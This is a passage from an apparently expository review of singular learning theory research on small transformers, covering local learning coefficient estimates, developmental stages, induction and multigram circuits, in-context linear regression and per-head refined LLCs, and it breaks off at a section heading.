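To go beyond bigrams, a model needs information about the order of the preceding tokens. It gets this from the positional embedding, which has one learned vector for each position in the sequence. Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the model relied on these vectors by setting them all to zero and measuring the loss at 13 positions, from the first to the thousandth. This made a negligible difference until step 900, after which the model performed worse without the embedding.

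By step 6,400, just before the end of the stage, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among these vectors, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The positions apparently lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, so nearby positions had similar vectors. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens.

The n-gram score measures how well the model completes common sequences of n tokens. These sequences are the first 1,000 words and word fragments in the full GPT-2 vocabulary that the smaller tokenizer splits into n pieces. The score is the model's average loss at position n of ordinary text divided by its average loss on the last token of these sequences. This ratio separates progress on the chosen sequences from a general improvement at using context. For n = 3 and n = 4, the score began to rise around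 the start of the stage, going from about 1 to several times that value.

The match at the start of stage 2 is therefore strong, but the account of the whole stage is less complete. Hoogland and colleagues describe n-grams as one natural next step after bigrams and mention skip-trigrams as an alternative. In a skip-trigram, the current token and one somewhere earlier in the text together predict the next token.

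Stage 2 also contains the earliest sign of the induction circuit. The heads that would become induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of the stage, before the model's predictions showed any sign of a circuit and about 7,500 steps before the heads' attention patterns started to change. They continued to compose with the first-layer heads that would become previous-token heads through stages 3 and 4, while their composition with other first-layer heads later weakened.

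Looking for the circuit's development only in stages 3 and 4 would miss this preparation. λ̂ rose steeply in stage 2, and the new connections may have contributed to the rise. But so much else was changing that the curve for the whole network cannot show how much.

### Stage 3: a small fall

Hoogland and colleagues measured previous-token attention on 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 random tokens. Random sequences contain no familiar words, so a high score indicates that a head attends to the preceding position whatever token is there. The second and fifth heads in the first layer began to score higher during stage 3 and became the circuit's previous-token heads.

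The timing is right, but λ̂ moved in an unexpected direction. If λ̂ rises when a network gains structure, it should have risen as the two specialized heads formed. Instead it fell by 1.57 while the loss also fell. The leading terms of the free energy formula rule out a transition in which the loss and λ both fall. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in λ̂ may be related to interactions between heads, and leave this to future work.

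The fall may also arise because the checkpoints are not minima, which lowers λ̂ by nβ times the amount by which the sampler can reduce the loss. At this model's nβ of 21.7, that amount would need to increase by only about 0.07 over the stage to produce the whole fall of 1.57. The loss dropped by 0.40 in the next stage, so the sampler could quite plausibly reach lower-loss weights more easily at the end of stage 3 than at the beginning. In that case the fall in λ̂ would still mark a real moment in training, just before rapid progress, but it would not be evidence of a simpler network.

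### Stage 4: the second half of the circuit

The prefix-matching score tests for induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, in which a token A occurs once in each half and a token B directly follows the first A. The score measures a head's attention from the second A to B. (The appendix of the published version describes it as attention to the first A, which does not fit the mechanism and is probably a slip.) In stage 4 the scores began to rise for the seventh and eighth heads in the second layer, the same two heads whose K-composition had appeared in stage 2.

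The model's use of context improved during the same stage, as measured by a fall in its in-context learning score. This score is the loss on the 500th token of a sequence minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 100,000 sequences, and it falls as the model makes better use of the additional text. The total loss also fell, and in sample texts the model became better at predicting "Dursley" after the name's first appearance, as expected from an induction circuit. Both results suggest that the score didn't fall merely because predictions early in the sequence got worse.

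This stage agrees best with the earlier mechanistic findings. λ̂ rises, two identifiable heads take on a known function, and the behaviour associated with that function appears. The evidence for where the stage ends is weaker than the evidence for where it begins, partly because λ̂ rises both before and after the end. The full circuit develops over three stages. Its heads begin to connect in stage 2, the previous-token heads form in stage 3, and the induction heads form in stage 4.

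### Stage 5: two thirds of training

Stage 5 lasted 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during it. But the loss fell by 0.34, nearly as much as in stage 4, so the model was evidently still learning, perhaps many small things that none of their measures could detect.

According to the published version, the procedure may divide this stage further, but the estimates late in training are too noisy to support any conclusion. In this run, the method therefore provided detailed information about the first third of training and very little about the rest.

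### A second way of finding turning points

In the 2024 preprint, Hoogland and colleagues also tried to detect stages without the LLC. They recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint and used principal component analysis to reduce them to three dimensions, which retained 78% of the variation. Training then appears as a curve in these three dimensions. They looked for moments when the curve turns sharply or briefly circles a fixed point, and required this to happen at the same time in every two-dimensional view.

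They found two such moments, at steps 7,000 and 17,700. These are close to the ends of stage 2 (step 6,500) and stage 4 (step 17,000), but they found none near the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500. Olsson and others had seen part of the earlier turning point in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so it is probably not peculiar to this small network.

This is useful support for the end of stage 4, because the method uses outputs and never perturbs the weights. But it calls for some caution, since principal component analysis produces smooth, regular curves even from a random walk. Requiring all the views to agree reduces the risk of an artifact but doesn't remove it. The published version bases its stages on the LLC alone.

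### Five seeds and a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues trained the model five times in all, with different initial weights and data orders. Stages 1 to 4 appeared in every run. The dip in stage 3 is so small that in a single run it could easily have been noise, but its recurrence in all five is strong evidence that it is a regular feature of λ̂ in this model. In three of the runs, the procedure split stage 5 into two stages.

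The paper shows the loss and λ̂ curves for the repeated runs, but its head-by-head analysis comes from one run. We therefore know that the boundaries recur, but have much less evidence that the circuit forms at the same boundaries each time. The scores for previous-token attention and prefix matching take little compute, so it would be easy to check this in the other four runs.

They also trained a one-layer model with the same design and 3,091,336 parameters. Its bigram score was lowest at step 900, as in the two-layer model. At that step, the positional embedding also became useful and the n-gram scores began to rise suddenly. This makes sense, since none of these changes depends on interaction between layers.

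In the one-layer model, however, step 900 was the second boundary in the LLC curve. λ̂ fell between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why. The two models went through very similar changes at the same time, but the one-layer model's LLC curve had an extra boundary at step 400, with no known counterpart in what the model was learning.

Hoogland and colleagues note that the fall in the one-layer model precedes a bump in the loss, as does the fall in stage 3 of the two-layer model. A one-layer network cannot contain the induction circuit, because the circuit needs a second layer to read the output of the first. Falls of this kind therefore do not require an induction circuit, which is some reason to doubt that the formation of previous-token heads explains the fall in stage 3.

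If the one-layer model's curve also had a peak near step 6,500 and a trough near step 8,500, the corresponding boundaries in the two-layer model could not be specific to the induction circuit. However, the comparison that Hoogland and colleagues describe covers only early development.

### Were the measures chosen to fit the boundaries?

Hoogland and colleagues first located the boundaries and then looked for changes that would explain the stages between them. With enough possible measures, someone could probably find a change to match almost any boundary. The researchers say that such measures are "post-hoc" and that using them requires knowing that a stage exists and something about what it contains. They think this is why a method that needs no such knowledge is valuable.

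The objection is strongest for stage 2. Hoogland and colleagues devised the n-gram score for their model and chose the sequences with a rule of thumb. They could have tested for skip-trigrams or other patterns instead, and nothing about the boundary gave them a reason in advance to prefer n-grams. They also devised the bigram score, but they had less freedom in choosing it. Bigram statistics are the best possible solution for a model that uses only one token of context, so they are obvious to look for early in training.

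The objection is much weaker for stages 3 and 4. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues had described the induction circuit and ways of measuring it before anyone estimated an LLC for this model. Hoogland and colleagues took the prefix-matching score, the composition scores and the setup for the in-context learning score from that work. They chose this kind of model because it was known to develop in-context learning, so they had reason to expect the circuit before they saw any stage boundaries.

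Even a measure that someone else defined can give weak support if a match is defined loosely. The five stages cover the whole of training, so every event falls within one of them. Saying that a score starts to rise in stage 4 is informative only if the rise starts near the beginning of the stage, or if someone predicted the stage beforehand. The minimum of the bigram score coincides with a stage boundary, so it is better evidence than the points where the head scores start to rise.

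To gauge how surprising that coincidence is, suppose four boundaries were placed at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000. The chance that at least one would fall within 10% of a given event is roughly one in eight. The bigram minimum, the first use of positions and the start of the rise in n-gram scores all occurred around step 900, but they shouldn't count as three separate successes, because all three are signs that the model has begun to use more than the current token.

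The order of events in stages 3 and 4 adds some weight to the evidence. A peak and a trough in λ̂ come close together. One half of a known circuit begins to form before the trough and the other after it, in the order information passes through them. Researchers would find it hard to produce this pattern by choosing convenient measures, since the circuit offers few alternatives. To remove the remaining doubt, they could fix the measures and the required precision in advance, then have one group mark the stage boundaries in a new run while another group dates the changes in the circuit without seeing those boundaries.

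### From "drives" to "and"

The work's title changed several times, and so did its claim about cause and effect. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop version of the language-model results, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues wrote that a network's internal structure develops "in tandem" with changes in the geometry of the loss. The title of a later preprint made the stronger claim that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. Hoogland and colleagues replaced "drives" with "and" in the title of the published version.

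The change withdrew the claim that degeneracy causes the stages. The experiments on the language model could not have supported that claim, because Hoogland and colleagues observed both λ̂ and the circuit but intervened on neither. The circuit's development could just as well cause the changes in λ̂. When a head takes on a function, the loss becomes sensitive to weights that previously made little difference, and this alone can raise λ̂.

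In an appendix to the published version, Hoogland and colleagues write that establishing a causal link between increasing degeneracy and the development of structure is beyond the scope of the paper and would require progress in relating Bayesian learning to gradient descent. An experiment could also test for the link directly by altering a network's degeneracy during training, without otherwise changing what it computes, and observing whether the induction circuit then forms earlier, later or not at all.

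## In-context linear regression: stages in which the estimate falls

In the language model, λ̂ fell only once, by 1.57 over 2,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer on a simpler problem, in-context linear regression, where λ̂ fell for more than half of training and lost about a third of its earlier gain. Neither noise nor the theory's usual account of stages easily explains a fall of that size.

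### Inferring a linear rule from examples

Each training sequence contains eight examples of a hidden linear rule. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y = a·x plus noise with variance 0.125. The list a holds the rule's four coefficients, which are drawn from a standard normal distribution for each sequence. The transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The loss is the squared error averaged over the eight predictions. Because the rule changes with each sequence, the transformer can predict well only by inferring it from the examples, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

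The transformer has two layers with four attention heads each and, unlike the language model, includes multilayer perceptrons. It has 51,717 parameters. Training ran for 500,000 steps, each on 256 new sequences. The same plateau procedure divided the run into five stages.

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in λ̂ | Independent findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts without using the earlier examples |
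| 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Predictions get worse for large inputs; many layer-normalization weights shrink to zero |
| 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

A network that ignores the earlier examples does best by always predicting zero, since positive and negative coefficients are equally likely. The mean square of the predictions fell to about 0.1, less than the noise variance, shortly after the end of stage 1. Hoogland and colleagues also trained similar models on finite sets of rules, whose average is not exactly zero. These models' predictions were closer to those of the average rule than to zero, so the models had learned more than to keep their outputs small. As with bigrams in the language model, a stage boundary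 falls close to the point where the network nearly solves a simpler problem with a known best answer.

In-context learning appeared during the first half of stage 2. At first the network improved on early examples and temporarily got worse on later ones. Its use of the later examples had stopped improving by about step 23,000, but its use of the early ones kept improving for the rest of the run. Neither change happened at the boundary at step 40,000.

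The loss of robustness also does not match the boundaries exactly. On inputs with more than about three times the usual variance, performance worsened mainly between steps 75,000 and 130,000, well after stage 3 began. Performance on rules with unusually large coefficients kept improving. The loss clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, so the LLC curve adds only the two later ones.

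### Why vanishing weights should lower the coefficient

The transformer keeps a vector of 64 components for each position in the sequence. Before each major operation, a layer-normalization module rescales this vector to a standard mean and variance, multiplies each component by a learned weight, and adds a learned bias. If a component's weight is zero, the next operation cannot read that component. In stages 3 and 4, a large fraction of the weights in the final module went to zero, and the network came to read its predictions from a handful of components.

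Each parameter with a quadratic effect contributes 1/2 to λ, so making 100 of them irrelevant lowers λ by 50. Hoogland and colleagues point out that when a final normalization weight is zero, the read-out weight for that component affects the output only through its product with the bias. If the bias is also zero, the read-out weight can take any value.

That argument holds the normalization weight at zero, but this weight is also free to vary in the definition of the LLC. The prediction depends on the product of the normalization weight and the read-out weight, just as the two-weight network depends on w₂w₁. Such a pair contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not the required product is zero, so these zeros alone would not reduce λ.

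Earlier weights could account for a larger reduction. The last matrix before the read-out has 64 rows of 64 weights, and each row writes to one component. If the read-out ignores a component, up to 64 weights in the corresponding row lose their effect, which could lower λ by as much as 32. But these weights may keep some influence, because the normalization uses the mean and variance of all 64 components, including ignored ones.

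Hoogland and colleagues found other kinds of collapse that could have a similar effect. The embedding, which converts the four input numbers and y into vectors, initially represented them in five independent directions. During the second half of stage 2, one direction shrank until it explained only 2.9% of the variance, while the others explained roughly 24% each. Losing a direction completely would make one weight per output of the next matrix irrelevant. Several attention heads also came to attend to the same positions for every input. The rise in λ̂ slowed when the embedding began to collapse.

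### Why the explanation remains a conjecture

The calculations above require weights that are exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data. Some layers' weights became small without coming very close to zero, and nobody knows how small a weight must be to affect λ̂ as an exact zero would. The timing also matches only loosely, since most of the normalization modules began to change halfway through stage 2, when λ̂ was still rising. Hoogland and colleagues did not intervene on the collapse, and they do not know whether it accounts for the whole fall in λ̂.

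The predicted size of the fall is too uncertain to help. The two falls total 56.4, equivalent to about 113 quadratic parameters, or fewer than two rows of the last matrix. A large collapse could easily produce a bigger fall. But λ̂ had risen by only about 170 beforehand, equivalent to 340 quadratic parameters out of more than 50,000, so most weights were probably contributing little already.

Checkpoints that were not minima could explain the small fall in λ̂ in the language model, but that explanation is much less plausible here. At this model's nβ of 66.7, it would account for the stage 4 fall of 44.1 only if the loss reduction available to the sampler grew by 0.66 during that stage, and the loss fell by only about 0.08 between the start of the stage and the end of training. For stage 3, the required growth is 0.18, while the loss fell by 0.15 over the rest of the run. Unless training stopped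 far short of the best nearby loss, the fall in λ̂ must have another cause.

The learning rate schedule may have contributed to the fall in λ̂, since Lau and colleagues found lower λ̂ at higher learning rates in image classifiers. The learning rate rose steadily until step 250,000 and then declined, while λ̂ fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000 and then rose slightly. A run with a constant learning rate would test whether the schedule contributed, and a run that prevents the normalization weights from shrinking would test the effect of the collapse.

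### What the free energy formula allows

In the theory's standard picture, λ rises at each transition. In stages 3 and 4, however, both the loss and λ̂ fell. If these estimates reflect the true LLC, the formula's two leading terms rule out such a transition. The theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics in deep linear networks has the same difficulty, since it also describes solutions of increasing complexity.

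The formula favours a move to lower λ at equal loss, but it doesn't explain why the network first reached the solution with higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this may come from a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Gradient descent might reach a complicated solution first because that solution is nearby, then move gradually towards a simpler one. They trained the network without weight decay or dropout, the usual ways of pushing a network towards simplicity, so any such pressure came from the optimizer or the architecture.

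Another possible explanation is that the formula's smaller terms could favour the earlier solution when n is small. They would have to be large, though, because at n = 1,000 a difference of 44.1 in λ changes the free energy by 44.1 × 6.9, or about 305. Nobody has calculated the smaller terms for this network, so they can't yet count as an explanation.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes a similar account of grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training data suddenly begins to generalize. In this account, the LLC ranks the solutions with near-zero loss, and the training dynamics determine when the network moves between them. The solution with lower λ generalizes better in grokking, but the regression transformer's predictions for unusually large inputs got worse as λ̂ fell, so a lower λ need not mean better performance outside the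 training distribution.

### Curvature and repeated runs

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss, using the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature began to fall around step 20,000, well before λ̂ did. Both fell in the first part of stage 3, but curvature began to rise again around step 120,000, while λ̂ went on to fall much further.

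The comparison is weak evidence that the LLC finds the right stages, because the LLC's own boundaries are the standard. The turn in curvature near step 20,000 is close to the point where the network stopped improving its use of later examples, and the embedding began to collapse at around the same time, but the plateau procedure marks no boundary there. A fairer test would compare both curves with a list of changes compiled without looking at either.

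Stages 1 to 5 appeared in all five seeds, with very little variation. Repeated sampling with different random numbers gave a standard deviation in λ̂ of about 4.2, averaged over training. The falls of 12.3 and 44.1 are well above this. The final rise of 3.56 is smaller, and the main reason to take it seriously is that it recurred across the seeds.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

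In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trade-off between loss and λ could explain the order in which a network learns two known solutions. All four researchers had also worked on the study above. They changed the problem so that each sequence used one of a fixed set of M rules. They trained a separate network for each of a range of M values from 1 to 32,768, plus one with unlimited rules. Each set contained all the smaller ones. The rules had eight coefficients, the sequences had 16 examples, and the main transformer had 2.65 million parameters.

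A network trained on a fixed set of M rules can succeed in two ways. The general solution is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients by least squares and shrinks them slightly towards zero. It works for any rule. The specialized solution stores the M rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does worse on new rules.

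For instance, suppose each rule has a single coefficient, which is always 1 or −1 in the training set. The network is given x = 1 and y = 0.6, with noise variance 0.125. The specialized solution weights the two rules by exp(−0.4²/0.25) and exp(−1.6²/0.25), or about 0.53 and 0.00004, so its estimate is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 0.6/1.125 = 0.53. The specialized estimate is better if the true coefficient must be 1 or −1, and the ridge estimate is better if it could be 0.5.

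At intermediate values of M, the networks approached the general solution and then moved away from it. Their loss on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose. The turning point came later as M increased, from step 2,570 at M = 16 to step 14,700 at M = 128. Carroll and colleagues expected this pattern because the solutions differ in the following ways.

| Number of rules M | Specialized solution compared with general one | Observed course of training |
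|---|---|---|
| Very low | Much lower loss, lower λ | Goes directly to the specialized solution |
| 16 to 128 | Lower loss, higher λ | Approaches the general solution, then the specialized one |
| 362 or more | Slightly lower loss, much higher λ | Approaches the general solution and stays there |

Networks with M = 182 or 256 ended between the two. As M grows, the specialized solution's accuracy advantage over the general one shrinks, and storing more rules should raise its λ. Both changes delay the point where the free energies cross, which matches the later turning point in training at larger M.

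To check the assumption about λ, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. They used the network trained with unlimited rules to represent the general solution and the networks with low M to represent specialized ones. λ̂ for the specialized solution increased with M and rose above the general solution's value at about the M where the temporary general solution began to appear. The explanation requires this result, because below that M the specialized solution has both lower loss and lower λ.

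But λ̂ for the specialized networks stopped rising once M exceeded 32, when according to the explanation it should keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only approximate the specialized solution. The final estimates for low M also came from chains that had not fully converged, which tends to make estimates too low and could shift the crossing. The general solution's λ̂ comes from a network trained on unlimited rules, so the comparison depends on that solution having a similar λ on data from only M rules.

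Estimates during training are a more direct test. If a network moves from the general to the specialized solution, λ̂ should rise around the turning point. It spiked there for some of the smaller intermediate values of M. For larger values the spike was weaker or absent, though λ̂ stayed higher than for the network with unlimited rules. In these runs the turning point came near or during a decline in λ̂ that affected every network, which may have hidden the rise. Carroll and colleagues think this decline may reflect the same collapse of weights as in the smaller transformer. They identified both solutions mainly from the networks' predictions, so they did not compare λ̂ with known circuits.

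### Other explanations of the order

Evidence that does not depend on the LLC also supports a trade-off of this kind. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) modelled training as a Bayesian choice between a general and a memorizing strategy, with a preference for simple strategies. After fitting three free parameters, they predicted the transformers' outputs very closely in linear regression and two other tasks without using the weights. This makes the trade-off more plausible, but the order of the solutions is weak evidence for the LLC in particular, because another account of complexity leads to the same order.

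The Bayesian explanation does not readily account for the results at large M. The specialized solution always has a slightly lower loss, so the posterior should eventually concentrate on it, yet networks trained on 362 or more rules never left the general solution. Short training alone does not explain this, because near this threshold the turning point came around step 30,000 of 150,000. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that limited capacity is part of the reason. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the collapse of weights makes later changes harder, but reach no firm conclusion.

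*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that predict sequences from K Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The general solution uses an induction circuit to count which symbols have followed the current one. The memorizing solution uses a different circuit to identify the chain and recall its probabilities. At low K, the network memorizes without first learning the full general solution, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to a race between the circuits. Under the trade-off account, the cause would instead be the memorizing solution's lower λ.

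They also observed that the general solution's lifetime grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is an upper threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ makes the solution last about four times as long. They suggest that above K₂ the network cannot reliably encode the individual chains and keeps the general solution indefinitely. A free energy crossing would come later as K increases, but still at some finite sample size, provided the network could represent the memorizing solution. Because Gibson and colleagues have traced the circuits for both solutions, estimating the LLC in their networks at low K could help decide whether a race or a difference in λ explains the switch to memorization.

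## Readings of single attention heads and the multigram circuit

Apart from Hitchcock and Hoogland's brief trial on single attention heads, every estimate so far gives one number for a whole network, so changes in different parts can cancel out. If the loss were a sum of separate terms, one for each head, a rise of 10 in one head's coefficient and a fall of 10 in another's would leave the total unchanged. In the two-layer language model, λ̂ fell by 1.57 during the stage in which two previous-token heads began to form. The curve can't show whether the fall came from those heads or from elsewhere in the network.

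*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimates a coefficient for each head in the same model to find out which parts were changing. It calls these restricted estimates refined LLCs, or rLLCs.

### Two changes to the estimator

Divide the weights w into v, the weights of one component, and u, all the others. The standard estimator perturbs all of them around the checkpoint w\* and returns nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*)). The weight-refined version freezes u at its checkpoint value u\* and samples only v, with density proportional to

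exp(−nβLₙ(u\*, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v\*‖²).

The sampler runs as before but discards the part of each step that would change u. The loss is still the whole network's, so the estimate reflects how much the network's predictions worsen when one component's weights are disturbed.

The data-refined version keeps the formula but replaces Lₙ with L′ₙ, the loss on some other dataset. The new loss both guides the sampler and enters the average. With both changes, the estimator is

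λ̂ = nβ(E[L′ₙ(u\*, v)] − L′ₙ(u\*, v\*)).

The rLLCs of separate components do not add up to the LLC of the whole, so an rLLC is not a component's share of a total. For the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the zero-loss parameters form a smooth curve and λ = 1/2. Freezing either weight at 1 makes the loss quadratic in the other, so each weight has an rLLC of 1/2, and the two sum to 1. At the centre of the cross, where the loss is w₁²w₂², the LLC is also 1/2, but freezing either weight at zero makes the other irrelevant, so both rLLCs are 0.

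Restricting the sampler to one component should reduce the error from checkpoints that are not minima, since only the slope in that component's weights matters. Changing the data can increase this error. Training minimizes the loss on the Pile, so even a fully trained checkpoint usually lies on a slope of the loss for code alone. In one of the repeated runs, some heads' estimates on code appear to dip below zero, although the LLC cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are probably not minima, and they trust the order of two heads' estimates more than the values.

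The rLLC estimates used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, with four chains of 200 draws. At this temperature, an estimate of 30 means that perturbing one head raises the loss by 1.0 on average. The paper's plots show that removing a second-layer head's normal output raises the loss by about 0.3 at most. A perturbed head can raise the loss more than a removed one because it sends wrong information to the rest of the network. A high rLLC may therefore partly reflect how much a head could raise the loss when perturbed, as well as how much it has learned.

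### Sixteen curves and four kinds of head

The model has eight heads in each of its two layers. Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 0:1 is the second head of the first layer and 1:5 is the sixth head of the second layer. The heads' curves look alike at the start of training and separate as it goes on.

To test whether the separation meant anything, the researchers labeled the heads without using the rLLC. They identified some heads by where those heads attend. They also mean-ablated each head, replacing its output with its average over the dataset. Out of 100,000 training samples, they kept the 1,000 token positions where the ablation raised the loss most, then checked what kind of pattern each position belonged to. They labeled a head "multigram" if it was not a previous-token, current-token or induction head. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that need not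 be adjacent, such as "prevent ... from".

| Label | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | The other five: 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 and 0:7 | The other six: 1:0 to 1:5 |

Wang and colleagues then grouped the curves automatically. They joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on GitHub code, then clustered the joined curves with four algorithms. The resulting groups, three in the first layer and two in the second, compare with the labels as follows.

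| Algorithm | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, ordinary distance | Matches the labels | Matches the labels |
| K-means, shape-based distance | Matches the labels | Matches the labels |
| Hierarchical clustering | Puts 0:5 with 0:1 and 0:4; splits the multigram heads | Matches the labels |
| K-means, time-warped distance | Same as hierarchical clustering | Puts 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads |

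A perfect match is unlikely to be luck. Randomly assigning the heads to groups of the right sizes would match the labels once in 168 attempts in the first layer and once in 28 in the second. However, Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye, and they based their final grouping on ordinary K-means, one of the algorithms that matched. The mismatched split of the first layer scored better on two of the three standard measures of clustering quality. The researchers reply, reasonably, that such measures are unreliable with only eight curves.

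With four groups in the second layer, three of the algorithms paired 1:3 with 1:5. This pair makes sense because ablation links 1:5 to closing brackets and quotation marks, and 1:3 to split constructions such as "neither ... nor". The same algorithms also paired 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, but the heads' labels don't clearly explain these pairs.

The estimates also correlated with how much a multigram head had memorized. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct multigrams among each head's 1,000 most affected positions and compared the count with the head's final rLLC. The squared correlation was 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. This would be expected if the rLLC measures the information needed to specify a head's weights. But the first layer has only five multigram heads and the second only six, so unrelated numbers would correlate this strongly about one time in 20 in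 the first layer and one time in 70 in the second.

Simpler measurements also separated many of the heads. The trace of the Hessian, restricted to each head's weights, distinguished the current-token head, but it was unstable and gave similar results for 1:6 and the multigram heads. Ablation scores clearly distinguished the previous-token heads and 1:7. They were also better than the rLLC at showing that 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces. The rLLC was better at distinguishing 1:6 and 0:5. In *38.2*, a podcast interview about this work, Hoogland told Filan (2024) that he thought many other techniques could group the heads too. The grouping is good evidence that rLLC curves carry information about what heads do, but weaker evidence that the rLLC is needed to get that information.

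### Specialization to code

Data refinement allowed a more specific prediction. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so induction heads should matter more there than in ordinary text, while heads that store common phrases should matter less. In the second layer, the estimates on GitHub code rose for induction heads and fell for the heads that store phrases.

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical rLLCs on the Pile, but 1:6 had a much higher rLLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 had specialized in the repeated patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the tokens most affected by removing 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like natural language. The published comparison consists of selected examples, so it supports the direction of the difference but doesn't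 measure its size.

The refined LLC (rLLC) on code peaked several thousand training steps earlier for head 1:7 than for head 1:6. To see when each head became useful, the researchers removed the other and measured the in-context learning score, which falls as the model makes better use of earlier text. With 1:7 removed, the fall coincided with the peak in the rLLC of 1:6, and the same held for 1:7 with 1:6 removed. The earlier analysis of the whole network had placed the formation of both heads in stage 4. The rLLC and the removal experiment both indicate that 1:7 formed first within that stage.

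### How the multigram circuit was found

The multigrams in this model are mostly three or four tokens long. A single attention head can handle a simple one, such as a pattern in which the next token depends on the current token and one earlier token. More complex patterns may require a combination of heads from both layers. For example, in text with a quotation inside parentheses, the model must close the quotation mark before the parenthesis.

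Wang and colleagues expected such cooperation to begin around stage 3, because that is when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They suspected that it would displace simpler patterns that the heads had already stored. To track those patterns, they replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two-layer model's predictions and those of a one-layer transformer on the same text. A head's rLLC under this loss should reflect the information it stores about patterns simple enough for one layer.

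These estimates resembled the ordinary ones early in training and began to diverge around stage 3. The estimates for the first layer's multigram heads started to fall, while those for the second layer's kept rising until stage 5 and then fell less. A fall was easy to explain for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which had helped with simple multigrams before taking on other roles. It was surprising for the first layer's multigram heads, because ablation showed that they worked mainly on multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that these heads were dropping simple multigrams to pass information to the second layer.

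The rLLCs suggested this hypothesis but could not establish it. Their fall could have another cause. As the two-layer model surpassed the reference, its checkpoints moved away from any minimum of the new loss. At nβ = 30, the estimate drops by 3 if the sampler can reduce that loss by 0.1, even if the head has lost no information. This effect could differ between the layers. The estimates also don't identify which heads pass information to each other, or what that information is.

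Three other methods supplied the missing evidence, the first of which was ablation at two points in training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, removing 0:7 mainly harmed bracket matching and similar patterns, as did removing 1:5. Over the same period, the handling of the phrase "years ago" moved from 0:0 to 1:0, so at least some multigrams migrated from the first layer to the second.

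The second method, path patching, tested whether 1:5 depended on the first layer. Wang and colleagues ablated all the multigram heads in the first layer and saved the resulting output of 1:5. They then ran the intact network with this saved output in place of 1:5's normal output, so any increase in loss had to come through 1:5. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, the loss rose from about the time they had predicted. With unnested brackets, the same intervention raised the loss somewhat during stage 4 but had little effect by the end of training. This difference is the strongest evidence for a circuit, because 1:5 apparently needs the other heads only when brackets are nested.

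Finally, they computed K-composition scores, which use the weights to measure how much a later head uses an earlier head's output. The scores between the two layers' multigram heads fell in stage 2 and rose together in stage 4, while those between the first layer's multigram heads and the induction heads declined. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of interaction the multigram circuit. The circuit includes eleven heads, but the path patching tested only the input to one of them. Hoogland told Filan that the researchers still did not fully understand the model.

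### A lead that other methods confirmed

Unlike the induction circuit, the multigram circuit was unknown before this work, so the researchers could not have chosen their measures to fit it. An unexpected curve in the refined LLC (rLLC) led them to ask a question about particular heads, and interventions on those heads supported the answer. The rLLC therefore passed a harder test than agreement with a known result.

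The test was not blind, because Wang and colleagues were already looking for cooperation between the layers in stage 3 and chose the one-layer reference to find it. The curves narrowed down where to look. Ablations and composition scores existed before the rLLC and might have found the circuit without it, though perhaps more slowly. The paper doesn't list other hypotheses from the curves that turned out to be wrong, so we can't tell how often such hypotheses are right. To measure this, someone could write down every hypothesis that the rLLC curves of a new model suggest, then test them all with ablation and path patching.

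The discovery also complicates the account of the whole network's stages, because the multigram heads began to work together during stage 4, which had seemed to match the induction circuit particularly well. The rise of 8.62 in λ̂ may reflect both circuits, and we can't tell from a boundary in the whole-network curve which circuit it marks.

### Seeds, model and reference data

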